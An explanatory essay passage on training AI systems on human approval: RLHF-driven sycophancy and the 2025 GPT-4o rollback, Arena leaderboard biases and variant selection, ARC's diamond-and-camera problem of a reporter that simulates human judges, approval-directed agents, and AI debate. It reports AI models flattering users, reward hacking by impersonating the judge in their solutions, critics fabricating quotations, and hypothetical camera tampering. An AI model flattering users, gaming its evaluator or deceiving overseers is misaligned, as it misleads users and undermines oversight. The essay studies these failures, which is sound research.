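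People still approved more of these models' wrong outputs after training in all three experiments. It is now uncertain whether ordinary RLHF causes this, and the 24-point figure shouldn't be used to estimate its effect. The programming result has held up best, but its reward came from a pair of easy tests rather than a model of anyone's preferences. It shows that a model trained to pass a weak check can learn to pass similar checks that people devise for themselves. Both experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards.

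### The GPT-4o update

There is less doubt that training on approval can go wrong in a real product. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

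A small change in the weight given to user ratings can reverse which answer training favors, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 points lower than a frank one on the main signal but 1 point higher on user ratings, and the developer multiplies the ratings by a weight w before adding them to the main signal. The frank answer has the higher total when w is below 0.5, and the flattering answer does when w is above 0.5. OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account doesn't show how much the user ratings contributed.

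The checks before the release had a similar weakness. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The trial couldn't have shown whether those testers were right, because it measured the same kind of approval that the model had learned to get, and if users like flattery, they will approve of a flattering model.

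### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Raters only mildly prefer agreement, but training on that preference can change a chatbot's behavior a lot. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes when this happens. To a first approximation, training makes agreement more common if the reward model scores agreeing answers higher, on average, than the chatbot's other answers.

A simplified case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a user has stated a mistaken belief and the original chatbot agrees with it 20% of the time. Raters choose the agreeing answer over the correction 60% of the time, so a Bradley–Terry reward model scores agreement 0.41 higher. When a developer trains with a KL penalty, the theoretical optimum multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(s·r), where r is the answer's reward and s is how strongly the developer optimizes for reward, then rescales the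 probabilities to add up to one. Since e^0.41 is about 1.5, the odds of agreement are multiplied by 1.5 to the power s.

| Strength of training (s) | Chatbot agrees with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

The raters' preference is 60% throughout, and the reward model predicts it exactly. Training uses the difference in scores to make the higher-scoring answer more frequent, rather than to match the 60% proportion, and stronger training increases this effect.

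The 2026 analysis proposes a penalty on agreement as a correction. In the example, subtracting 0.41 from the score of every agreeing answer would hold the rate at 20%. But users are often right, and a uniform penalty would also discourage the chatbot from agreeing with them when they are. To penalize only mistaken agreement, the developer has to know which users are wrong, and the raters' choices don't show that.

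## Leaderboards built from human votes, compared with measured correctness

People usually compare models from different companies using a *preference leaderboard*, a ranking computed from human votes between pairs of answers. The best known is Arena, which began in 2023 as a university research project called Chatbot Arena and is now a company. Arena says it has collected more than 82 million votes.

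### From votes to a ranking

On Arena, a visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models whose names are hidden. The visitor votes for one answer or calls a tie, and then sees the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear affect the ranking.

Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, as developers do when they train reward models, but it gives each language model one score instead of scoring each answer. A win over a strong opponent therefore raises a model's score more than a win over a weak one. Arena then converts the scores to a scale like that of chess ratings, where a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64% and a 10-point lead means 51.4%.

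Under Arena's rules of April 2026, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the board. Arena shows new and leading models more often than others and reweights the votes to compensate. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records other corrections. In September 2025, Arena began discarding votes from people whose voting patterns looked arbitrary. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Voters in these chats favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena estimated both effects and removed them from the scores.

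Those corrections are easy to defend because showing an answer on the left doesn't make it better. Correcting for features that might be part of quality is harder, since each voter decides what "better" means. Someone who asks for a poem knows which of two poems they like, but someone who asks whether two drugs are safe together usually doesn't know the answer and so may not be able to tell which response is correct.

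### What style control removes

In 2024 the research group that then ran the site introduced *style control*, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes. It adds a term for presentation to the Bradley–Terry formula. If A and B have scores s_A and s_B, the chance that A wins becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + c·z)),

where z measures how much the two answers differ in some feature, such as length, and c is how strongly voters respond to it. The regression estimates c together with the scores. For length, z starts as the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, so 500 tokens against 520 counts as almost equal (0.02) and 20 against 40 as very different (0.33). LMSYS then normalized these values so that features could be compared.

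Arena's analysis controlled for length and for the number of headers, lists and bold phrases. Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.019 to 0.031 for the other three. If the features were normalized by dividing by the standard deviation, a length advantage of one standard deviation would give a model a 56% chance of beating an otherwise equal model. Controlling for all four features moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Arena later extended the method to emojis and to how positive an answer sounds.

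Users of a rival leaderboard showed similar preferences. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer won 67% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests they read the delay as a sign of careful thought. Controlling for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

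Style control estimates which model people would prefer if the answers were alike in the chosen features, not which model is right more often. LMSYS acknowledges that length can go together with quality, so the correction may penalize a model whose answers are long for good reason. It also doesn't account for votes won by false answers of ordinary length in plain prose. The effects of style also vary between uses, and in August 2025 Arena stopped applying the correction by default on its leaderboard for models that search the web.

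### Checking two million claims

In July 2026, Arena added a direct check of the claims in answers. It randomly sampled about 170,000 battles (its term for comparisons) and extracted more than 2 million separate claims from the answers. It kept only claims that were objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web, such as "The current US president is 82 years old" but not "the current president is doing a good job." AI agents searched for evidence on each claim and estimated the probability that it was true. Arena adjusted these probabilities using a set of claims whose truth it had already verified.

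About 87% of the claims were true in ordinary chats and 89% in chats with web search. The average answer contained about five claims in ordinary chats and nearly ten in search chats. If errors were spread evenly, about half of the ordinary answers and two thirds of the search answers would contain at least one false claim. Errors probably cluster in bad answers, so the real shares should be lower, but voters must often be choosing between two answers that both contain mistakes.

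Arena uses the claims to decide a second, factual contest between the two answers. If the claims in A have an average probability a of being true, and those in B have an average of b, A's result is

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)/T).

Arena sets T so that these results vary as much as human votes do. If T were 0.1, an answer averaging 95% would score 0.73 against one averaging 85%. Answers that make no checkable claims need separate rules:

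| Checkable claims | Factual result |
|---|---|
| Both answers make some | The formula above |
| One answer does, and its claims are true overall | Tie |
| One answer does, and its claims are false overall | The answer with the false claims loses |
| Neither answer does | The battle counts only toward human preference |

A model can't lose the factual contest by saying nothing. Arena relies on the human votes to penalize empty answers. It combines the two contests by choosing the scores that minimize

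(1 − w)·(misfit to the votes) + w·(misfit to the factual results),

plus a small penalty that keeps the scores from becoming extreme. The weight w is 25% by default, and visitors have to turn the adjustment on.

Suppose there are only two models, voters choose A over B 60% of the time, and A's factual results average 0.4. If each misfit is averaged over its battles, a 25% weight on factual results gives A a fitted win rate of 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%, so A stays ahead. B would overtake A only if A's factual results averaged less than 0.2. But if voters chose A only 52% of the time, an average below 0.44 would be enough. The adjustment therefore matters most among models that voters find hard to separate, as those near the top often are.

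Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' preference scores and their factuality scores, and describes the two as largely orthogonal. As the weight on factuality rose, OpenAI's GPT and SpaceXAI's Grok models gained points or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models lost points or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell heavily. Preference scores have risen over time for nearly every company, but only OpenAI's flagship models have become steadily more factual.

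Most of the models ranked highest by preference lost points. This alone doesn't show that voters reward falsehood, because models that lead on one measure will usually be closer to average on any other measure that is only weakly related to it.

The factuality score is also an imperfect measure of quality. It averages over claims, so a dangerous drug dose counts the same as a wrong date. An answer with one false claim in ten scores 90%, and adding ten obvious truths would raise it to 95%. Voters may not penalize this padding, because they tend to like long answers. In *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, Arena admits that its checking is "very pedantic" and says that most people would prefer a helpful answer that is 90% true to a nearly empty one that is entirely true. So the correlation is weak partly because voters miss errors and partly because they care about other things,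 and the audit doesn't show how much each contributes.

### Rankings checked against answer keys

Remeli and Hardt (2026) got a much more encouraging result in *Correct Looks Better*, using questions with known answers. Their five benchmarks covered science, grade-school math, general reasoning and obscure facts. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out an answer. A small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, then compared two answers at a time without the answer key and chose the one it judged more likely to be correct. Remeli and Hardt used these choices to compute Bradley–Terry scores for the models, then compared the ranking by score with the ranking by accuracy.

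| Benchmark | Models ranked | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12 | 6% |
| GSM8K | 27 | 7.4% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 13 | 7.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 10 | 8.9% |
| SimpleQA | 11 | 20% |

A random ranking would get half the pairs wrong. On the first four benchmarks, the rank correlation with accuracy was above 0.9.

Comparing answers worked least well on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, also had its lowest accuracy there, answering only 4.9% of the questions correctly itself. Comparing answers still worked better than asking this judge to mark each answer right or wrong, a method that put 38% of the pairs in the wrong order. With a much stronger judge, OpenAI's o3, the two methods did about equally well.

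It may seem odd that a judge who doesn't know the answers can rank models by how many they get right. It works because small advantages add up over many questions. Suppose model A answers 70% of questions correctly and model B answers 60%, and their mistakes are independent. Only A is right on 28% of questions, only B is right on 18%, and they are both right or both wrong on the other 54%. Say the judge picks the correct answer 60% of the time when there is exactly one, and otherwise flips a coin. A's win rate is

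0.28 × 0.6 + 0.18 × 0.4 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 51%.

This is a narrow lead, and it would take about 10,000 comparisons to detect reliably, but it is in the right direction.

A slight preference for B's style could reverse the ranking. If the judge picked B's answer 55% of the time on questions where the models are equally right or wrong, A's win rate would fall to 48%. In Remeli and Hardt's data, correcting for length, formatting and the judge's preference for its own company's models barely changed the results, even though the models were equally right or wrong in 58% of comparisons and style could therefore have distorted the ranking substantially.

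This seems to be because the traits the judge penalized were usually signs of a weaker model. Some models failed to stop after their final answer and repeated parts of it. Remeli and Hardt added such repetition to answers to test its effect. When both answers were right or both were wrong, adding it to one cut o3's chance of choosing that answer from 65% to 29%. When only one answer was right, the repetition had no clear effect. Models that repeated themselves also tended to be less accurate, so a judge that penalized repetition would still rank the models in roughly the right order.

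This makes the result less reassuring for a leaderboard that companies compete on. A developer could stop a model from repeating itself without making it more accurate, and the clue would then mislead the judge. Remeli and Hardt didn't test models that developers had tuned to win comparisons, and they call this an open question.

### Why the two results differ

The two studies are less contradictory than they look, because they compare different verdicts with different measures of quality.

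| | Arena's audit | Remeli and Hardt |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Visitors to the site | AI judges |
| What the evaluator chooses | The answer they prefer | The answer more likely to be correct |
| Prompts | Whatever visitors ask | Benchmark questions with a known answer |
| Measure of quality | Average truth of the claims made | Share of questions answered correctly |
| Agreement | Weak positive correlation | Rank correlation above 0.9 on four of five |

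The difference in instructions alone could explain much of the gap. Choosing a friendly answer over a slightly more accurate one is a mistake for an AI judge asked about correctness, but not for a visitor choosing the answer they prefer.

How closely votes match measured correctness also depends on the prompts. A grade-school math problem has one right answer, which a judge can often find by working through it. When the prompt asks for a travel plan, many answers can be good, and one may be better for reasons that have little to do with its factual claims. A plan could win because it allows enough time between trains, even if it gets a museum's opening date wrong.

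The measures of quality also reward different abilities. Suppose one model attempts all of 100 questions and gets 60 right, while another attempts 40 and gets 36 right. The first gives more correct answers, but 40% of its answers are wrong, compared with 10% for the second. Most benchmarks would rank the first model higher, while Arena's factuality score would favor the second. SimpleQA is the benchmark closest to Arena's measure, because Remeli and Hardt scored models on the share of attempted questions they got right and excluded comparisons involving unattempted answers. Agreement was also weakest on SimpleQA, although the judge's ignorance of the subject may be the main reason.

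Even a poor judge can tell a very weak model from a very strong one. Remeli and Hardt started with a pool that ranged from a one-billion-parameter Gemma model to Claude Opus 4, and they dropped models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's. They report that this filter made little difference to the correlations. The wide range of ability probably had a larger effect.

Neither study shows how well human votes would rank models on questions with known answers. Someone could test this by showing Arena's voters the models' answers to benchmark questions. If the voters' ranking matched accuracy, the weak correlation in the audit would mostly be due to what people ask and what they want. If it didn't, voters would be missing errors that a small AI model can catch.

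### How good single votes are

Surge AI checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one vote, the voter preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches, and the rectangular one has 117.

The cake pan vote was clearly wrong, but the 52% disagreement rate is hard to interpret. Surge AI sells human evaluations to AI companies, so it gains if they stop trusting free votes. It doesn't explain how it chose the votes, who reviewed them or how it treated ties. If there were no ties, two people choosing at random would disagree half the time, so the figure would mean that Surge AI could learn nothing from Arena's votes about which answer is better.

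*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found better agreement. Three experts reviewed a sample of 100 votes on AI systems that search the web. Excluding ties, they agreed with the voters 68% of the time, close to the rate at which OpenAI's trained raters agreed with each other. The paper doesn't treat either side as correct, since only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted. Miroyan and colleagues built the platform they were checking, and with only 100 votes, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

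Their larger analysis covered about 12,000 votes collected from March to May 2025 and found that people preferred answers with more citations. They then used a language model to check whether the cited pages in roughly 800 conversations supported the claim, contradicted it or were irrelevant. In a Bradley–Terry regression, the coefficient was 0.29 for the number of supporting citations and 0.27 for the number of irrelevant ones. Voters apparently gave almost as much credit for an irrelevant citation as for a supporting one.

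This is a correlation, and answers with many irrelevant links may be better in other ways. A citation could also count as irrelevant because the model reasonably inferred something the page didn't state. But the simplest explanation is that most people see a citation but don't click on it. If so, a developer could raise a model's score by adding links, regardless of what the linked pages say.

However, voters do give some weight to facts. Miroyan and colleagues also compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one with web search and one without, on the ordinary chat board. They turned off inline citations so voters couldn't reward them. The two versions did about equally well overall, but voters preferred the one with search when the prompt asked for a fact. It gave more precise dates, names and figures. Some voters presumably knew enough to judge these details, though others may only have liked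 the precision.

### Entering the best of many variants

Companies can also use best-of-n selection on whole models, by testing many variants on a leaderboard.

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users soon noticed that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the version on the leaderboard. Meta had labeled its entry experimental, but LMArena said in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." LMArena then added the public version and changed its rules.

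The entry's early popularity lasted. In data released that July, which LMArena's *Arena-Rank* uses as an example, the experimental version still ranked ninth, just above Gemini 2.5 Flash. On Scale AI's board, the public version ranked last of 13 models before style control, while a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked fifth. The comparison is rough because the two boards have different users and opponents, but it fits the view that the customized style was winning votes.

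Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before the Llama 4 release, and that Google had tested ten. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best one tends to get a score that is too high, because the top score is usually due partly to luck.

Singh and colleagues tried this themselves by submitting two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The site gave each score a margin of error of about 21 points, so a gap this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them.

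Singh and colleagues' simulation is less useful. They report in one passage that testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. Arena pointed out in its reply that the size of the effect depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, enough to win 51.6% of votes against an equally good model. It added that the gain disappears as new votes come in, that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024, and that any company could test models privately.

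Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several critics work at Cohere, whose models compete on the board, and Arena earns its money by selling evaluations to AI companies. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, thought the site's first replies had avoided the main point, that companies could pick the best of many scores and hide the rest.

Arena is right that new votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but the part that comes from bias remains. If a company tests 27 variants that are equally accurate but differ in tone, the one with the most appealing tone will win, and it will keep winning as new votes come in because voters prefer it. Arena says that testing helps companies find their best models, which is true if "best" means most preferred.

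Companies may also use Arena's data to learn what voters like. Arena shares user conversations with the developers whose models it tests, and Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. When they trained a model on a mixture that was 70% Arena data, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human voters, so the figure doesn't show how much a model would gain on Arena's leaderboard.

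Arena has since partly changed its rules. Companies may still test several variants in private, but if they release one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. According to its *Product Changelog*, Arena also launched a ranking in July 2026 that needs no new votes because it uses reward models trained on millions of earlier ones. A developer who optimizes for that ranking could exploit the reward models' mistakes as well as the voters'.

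### When two votes decide first place

A ranking can also depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In an older Chatbot Arena dataset with 57,477 votes, removing two (0.003%) was enough. In both votes, one version of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Without those losses, that version moved from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4.

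Huang and colleagues' finding is a good reason not to care which of two nearly equal models is first, but it is weak evidence about whether voters recognize quality. They searched for the most damaging votes to remove, and dropping two at random would almost never matter. The two leaders were also nearly tied. In professional basketball, the same test could change the top team by dropping 17 of 109,892 games (0.015%), and few people would say that basketball results are mostly noise.

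When scores are close, someone could manipulate a leaderboard with little effort. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work finding that a few hundred fake votes out of 1.7 million could significantly change the top of the ranking.

The AI ranking that proved hardest to change was MT-bench, where experts had compared answers to 80 carefully designed questions. Changing its leader took 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. This may be because experts vote more consistently or because the questions separate the models better. MT-bench also had only six models, which leaves fewer chances for a near tie. Rankings based on human votes weren't consistently easier to change than those based on AI judges' votes.

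### When the automatic check is the worse judge

The comparisons so far have checked human verdicts against measured correctness. In programming, the reverse can make sense, because correctness is usually measured with automatic tests, and expert judgment may be a better guide than the tests to whether code is good.

SWE-bench Verified was long the standard test of AI coding. It gives a model a real problem report from an open-source project and checks the model's fix by running tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI declared in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A test can do this by requiring a detail missing from the problem report, such as a particular function name. A model that remembers the original fix will get the name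 right, while one that solves the problem independently may fail. In the approval identity, with the tests as the evaluator, t is too low, and it is lowest for models that haven't seen the answer.

Tests can also accept code that an expert would reject. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), the research group METR gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready to be added to the projects. Common problems were missing documentation, too few new tests and code that would be hard to maintain. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, to review AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes.

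These were mostly older models, and they couldn't revise their code after a review, as a human programmer could. Maintainers also disagree with each other, and a project's style preferences may not matter to anyone outside it. But people who have to maintain code for years have good reason to care whether others can read it, and a test that only runs the code can't measure that.

Newer benchmarks are designed to predict whether a project's maintainer would merge an AI-written change. Cognition, which makes coding agents, launched *FrontierCode 2.0* for this purpose in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 49.1%, in the comparison Anthropic published the following month in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

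Maintainers are better placed than most Arena voters to judge code because they know the project, can take their time, and have to keep working with the result. Dropping the tests would still be a mistake, because Wen and colleagues found that people who can read and run code still miss errors in it.

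## Whether a system trained on human verdicts can learn to report the truth

Developers want AI systems to do some work that nobody can follow in detail, but they will still have to train those systems partly on people's judgments of the results. A system trained this way might learn to report what it takes to be true, or what a person would conclude. These two kinds of system would give the same answer to every question that people judge correctly, so developers can't use those questions to tell which kind they have built.

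### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out this problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond by operating a vault full of machinery. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan and carries out the plan whose predicted video people would rate highest. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera so that the video would still look perfect.

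To predict what a tampered camera will show, the system must in some sense represent the tampering. ARC therefore considers training an extra component, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the system's internal state. People label the training examples by looking at the plans and videos. An honest reporter, which ARC calls the "direct translator," would use the internal state to find where the diamond is and report it in human terms. A *human simulator* would work out what a person would conclude from the plan and the video, and give that answer. If a robber has left a convincing fake, the honest reporter would answer no and the human simulator would answer yes.

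Suppose people label 100 diamonds as real or fake and get five wrong because those five are fakes that look real. An honest reporter that is right about all 100 diamonds matches 95 labels, while a perfect human simulator matches all 100. Training rewards matching the labels, so it favors the simulator, even though the simulator is wrong about five diamonds.

A system that simulates the labelers matches more labels than one that reports the truth only if the labelers' mistakes are predictable. If the labelers had clicked the wrong button on five random examples out of 100, nobody could have known which five, so the simulator's best guess would have been the truth every time. Both systems would then match 95 labels.

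With perfect labels, both reporters would score 100, and which one the system learns would depend on something else about the training. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano gives a reason to expect the simulator. A system that already has to predict people can reuse that ability to answer questions, whereas to answer honestly it may have to learn a new way to translate its knowledge into human language.

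ARC suggests reducing the influence of wrong labels by penalizing an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong, and by training another AI to point out reasons for doubt. If these doubts led people to set aside 40 of the 100 examples, including the five fakes, both reporters would match all 60 that remained, so training would still not favor the honest one. If an honest reporter needs 10,000 examples to learn its task, ARC estimates that training can tolerate only an error rate well below one in 10,000.

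### Looking for a test that the simulator fails

ARC's researchers propose a training method, then try to describe a case in which it would fail. One proposal is to have the vault's operator write the labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could find. The operator uses one of them, and an observer who checks only for three others sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer will give answers that differ from the labels, but one that simulates a person who checks for all hundred flaws will match them. That reporter will still miss tampering that relies on physics no human understands.

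Another approach is to look for odd patterns across many answers. Suppose repeatedly reading one part of the computer's memory helps the AI tamper with the camera, and people don't know this. After the AI does it, the diamond looks safe about half the time. The system predicts a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the AI stops the robber. A person who sees a safe-looking diamond would consider those two explanations equally likely, but very unlikely to both be true.

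The simulator's answers will therefore average about 25% for tampering, 25% for a foiled robbery and 0.25% for both. If the two events were independent, both would happen about 6% of the time. An honest reporter's answers would not show this gap, so a developer could penalize reporters whose answers do. But ARC found that a dishonest reporter could learn to adjust its answers until the gap disappeared.

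The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for better ideas. One entry described in its *ELK prize results* would reward reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state, since a simulator depends only on what a person could see. The counterexample is a simulator that uses the internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the explanations a person would consider possible, so its answers vary a great deal without being more honest.

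ARC uses a demanding standard, counting a method as a failure if it can describe any plausible case in which the method would go wrong. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training. Their argument shows that good performance on the labels is not evidence of honesty, but it doesn't show that dishonesty is likely.

### The case for aiming at approval anyway

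If training on verdicts tends to produce predictors of verdicts, a developer could accept this and try to make predicted approval safe to act on. Christiano proposed something like this in 2014. An *approval-directed agent* estimates the rating its overseer would give each possible action after long consideration, and takes the action with the highest expected rating.

The alternative he had in mind was a system that pursues a goal fixed in advance. If the developer gets that goal slightly wrong, a capable system has a reason to hide the mistake and resist correction, which would interfere with the goal. An approval-directed agent would accept correction as long as its overseer approved of it. If an apathetic overseer rated actions carelessly, the agent would probably do mediocre work, and somebody would notice. The developer also wouldn't have to decide now what the system should do in unforeseen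 situations. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* explains that the hope was that such a system wouldn't lie to its supervisors, since they wouldn't want it to, but adds that this sounds much simpler than it is.

The drawback is that the agent acts on an idea only if the overseer can see its merit. In chess, it makes the moves its overseer thinks are good, even if it could find better ones.

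The agent's choice also depends on the overseer's rating scale. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and taking a detour has 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to a fatal one and 0.995 to the detour, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour's is higher, so the agent takes the detour. Verdicts that only record which option was better, like the votes used to train most reward models, leave out how bad the worse option was.

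One objection to the proposal is that an agent that searches through enough actions will tend to find the ones its overseer overrates, for the same reason that best-of-n selection finds answers with inflated scores. If it searches through long sequences of actions, it might even find one whose description would manipulate the overseer into approving. Christiano's answer is to have the agent choose one action at a time and to give the overseer AI help that improves along with the agent, so that the overseer stays more capable than whatever process proposes the actions. Whether anyone can build such help is uncertain.

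He also worried about how much imagined reflection to ask for. A person's judgment after a few hours at a desk is probably a better version of their current judgment, but thinking for a very long time might change their priorities and move their verdict away from what they want today.

Hidden information seems to me the most serious difficulty. An overseer who sees only the vault's video will approve of a plan that fakes the video, however long they think about it. Approval is a safe target only if the overseer can find out what the agent knows, and the honest reporter was supposed to solve that problem.

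### Helping evaluators with critiques and debate

A developer can also try to reduce the number of wrong verdicts. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. Proponents hope that lies are harder to defend than the truth when an opponent is looking for mistakes.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on statements about little-known science and technology. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange, and chose again. The experimenters knew which statement was true, so they measured correctness directly. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

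The debate figures are consistent with 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. That is a real improvement, but 53 out of 92 isn't reliably better than the 50% expected from coin flips. Combining several people's answers by weighted voting did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. AI judges gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance.

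In an earlier experiment, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people also judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing one adviser. When the adviser agreed with what the person already believed, accuracy rose only from 60.0% to 61.3%.

Debaters can also win votes through style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as jargon, extra length or fallacious reasoning. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward that side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers assigned the manipulative style equally often to the side accusing the real culprit and the side accusing an innocent suspect. They kept only manipulations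 that swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical attempt might have less effect, but a debater trained to win would also learn to keep the manipulations that worked.

A single critic may provide most of the benefit of a debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles, which the researchers could check automatically. They compared judges that heard only from the solution's author with judges that also heard from a critic. In three of five pairings of models, the critic cut the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved (f in the approval identity) by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions that it approved (t) changed little. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference.

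In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge checked the solution much less often after receiving a critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can test for both problems before relying on a critic.

A critic weaker than the model it criticizes can still be useful if the stronger model does the revising. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports improvements on GPQA, a set of science questions with an answer key, and on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions. The critic only has to suggest a useful direction for the revision, not solve the problem or give a final verdict.

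### What happens when a model trains against a critic

These experiments tested debate without training the debaters to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on competition-style math problems. A smaller model judged whether each solution was correct, and its verdict set the reward. In the debate version, the trained model also played a critic, who earned more when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy, not in this training.

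With the judge alone, rewards kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to impersonate the judge or the absent critic in comments in its solutions, and by 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate as before, and the model's accuracy held near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
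|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key, or only about two percentage points. Holding accuracy steady is probably worth more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and therefore doesn't know when to stop training with the judge alone.

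The critic also needed restrictions. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. The researchers think players trained with debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

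### Whether debate only moves the problem to the judge

Some critics object that debate replaces one prediction problem with another. A developer who can't hire a human judge for every debate will train a model to judge instead, and that model may learn to judge honestly or to predict what human judges would say. If jargon sways human judges, a model that predicts their verdicts perfectly will favor it too.

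In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train a critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this well. When they instead rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. Apparently, a critic can recognize the truth and still struggle to convince the judge of it.

Moving the problem may still make it easier. A counterexample to a program can be hard to find, but checking one takes a single run. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, judges approved wrong solutions less often, which suggests that they benefit from this, at least on tasks where claims are easy to check.

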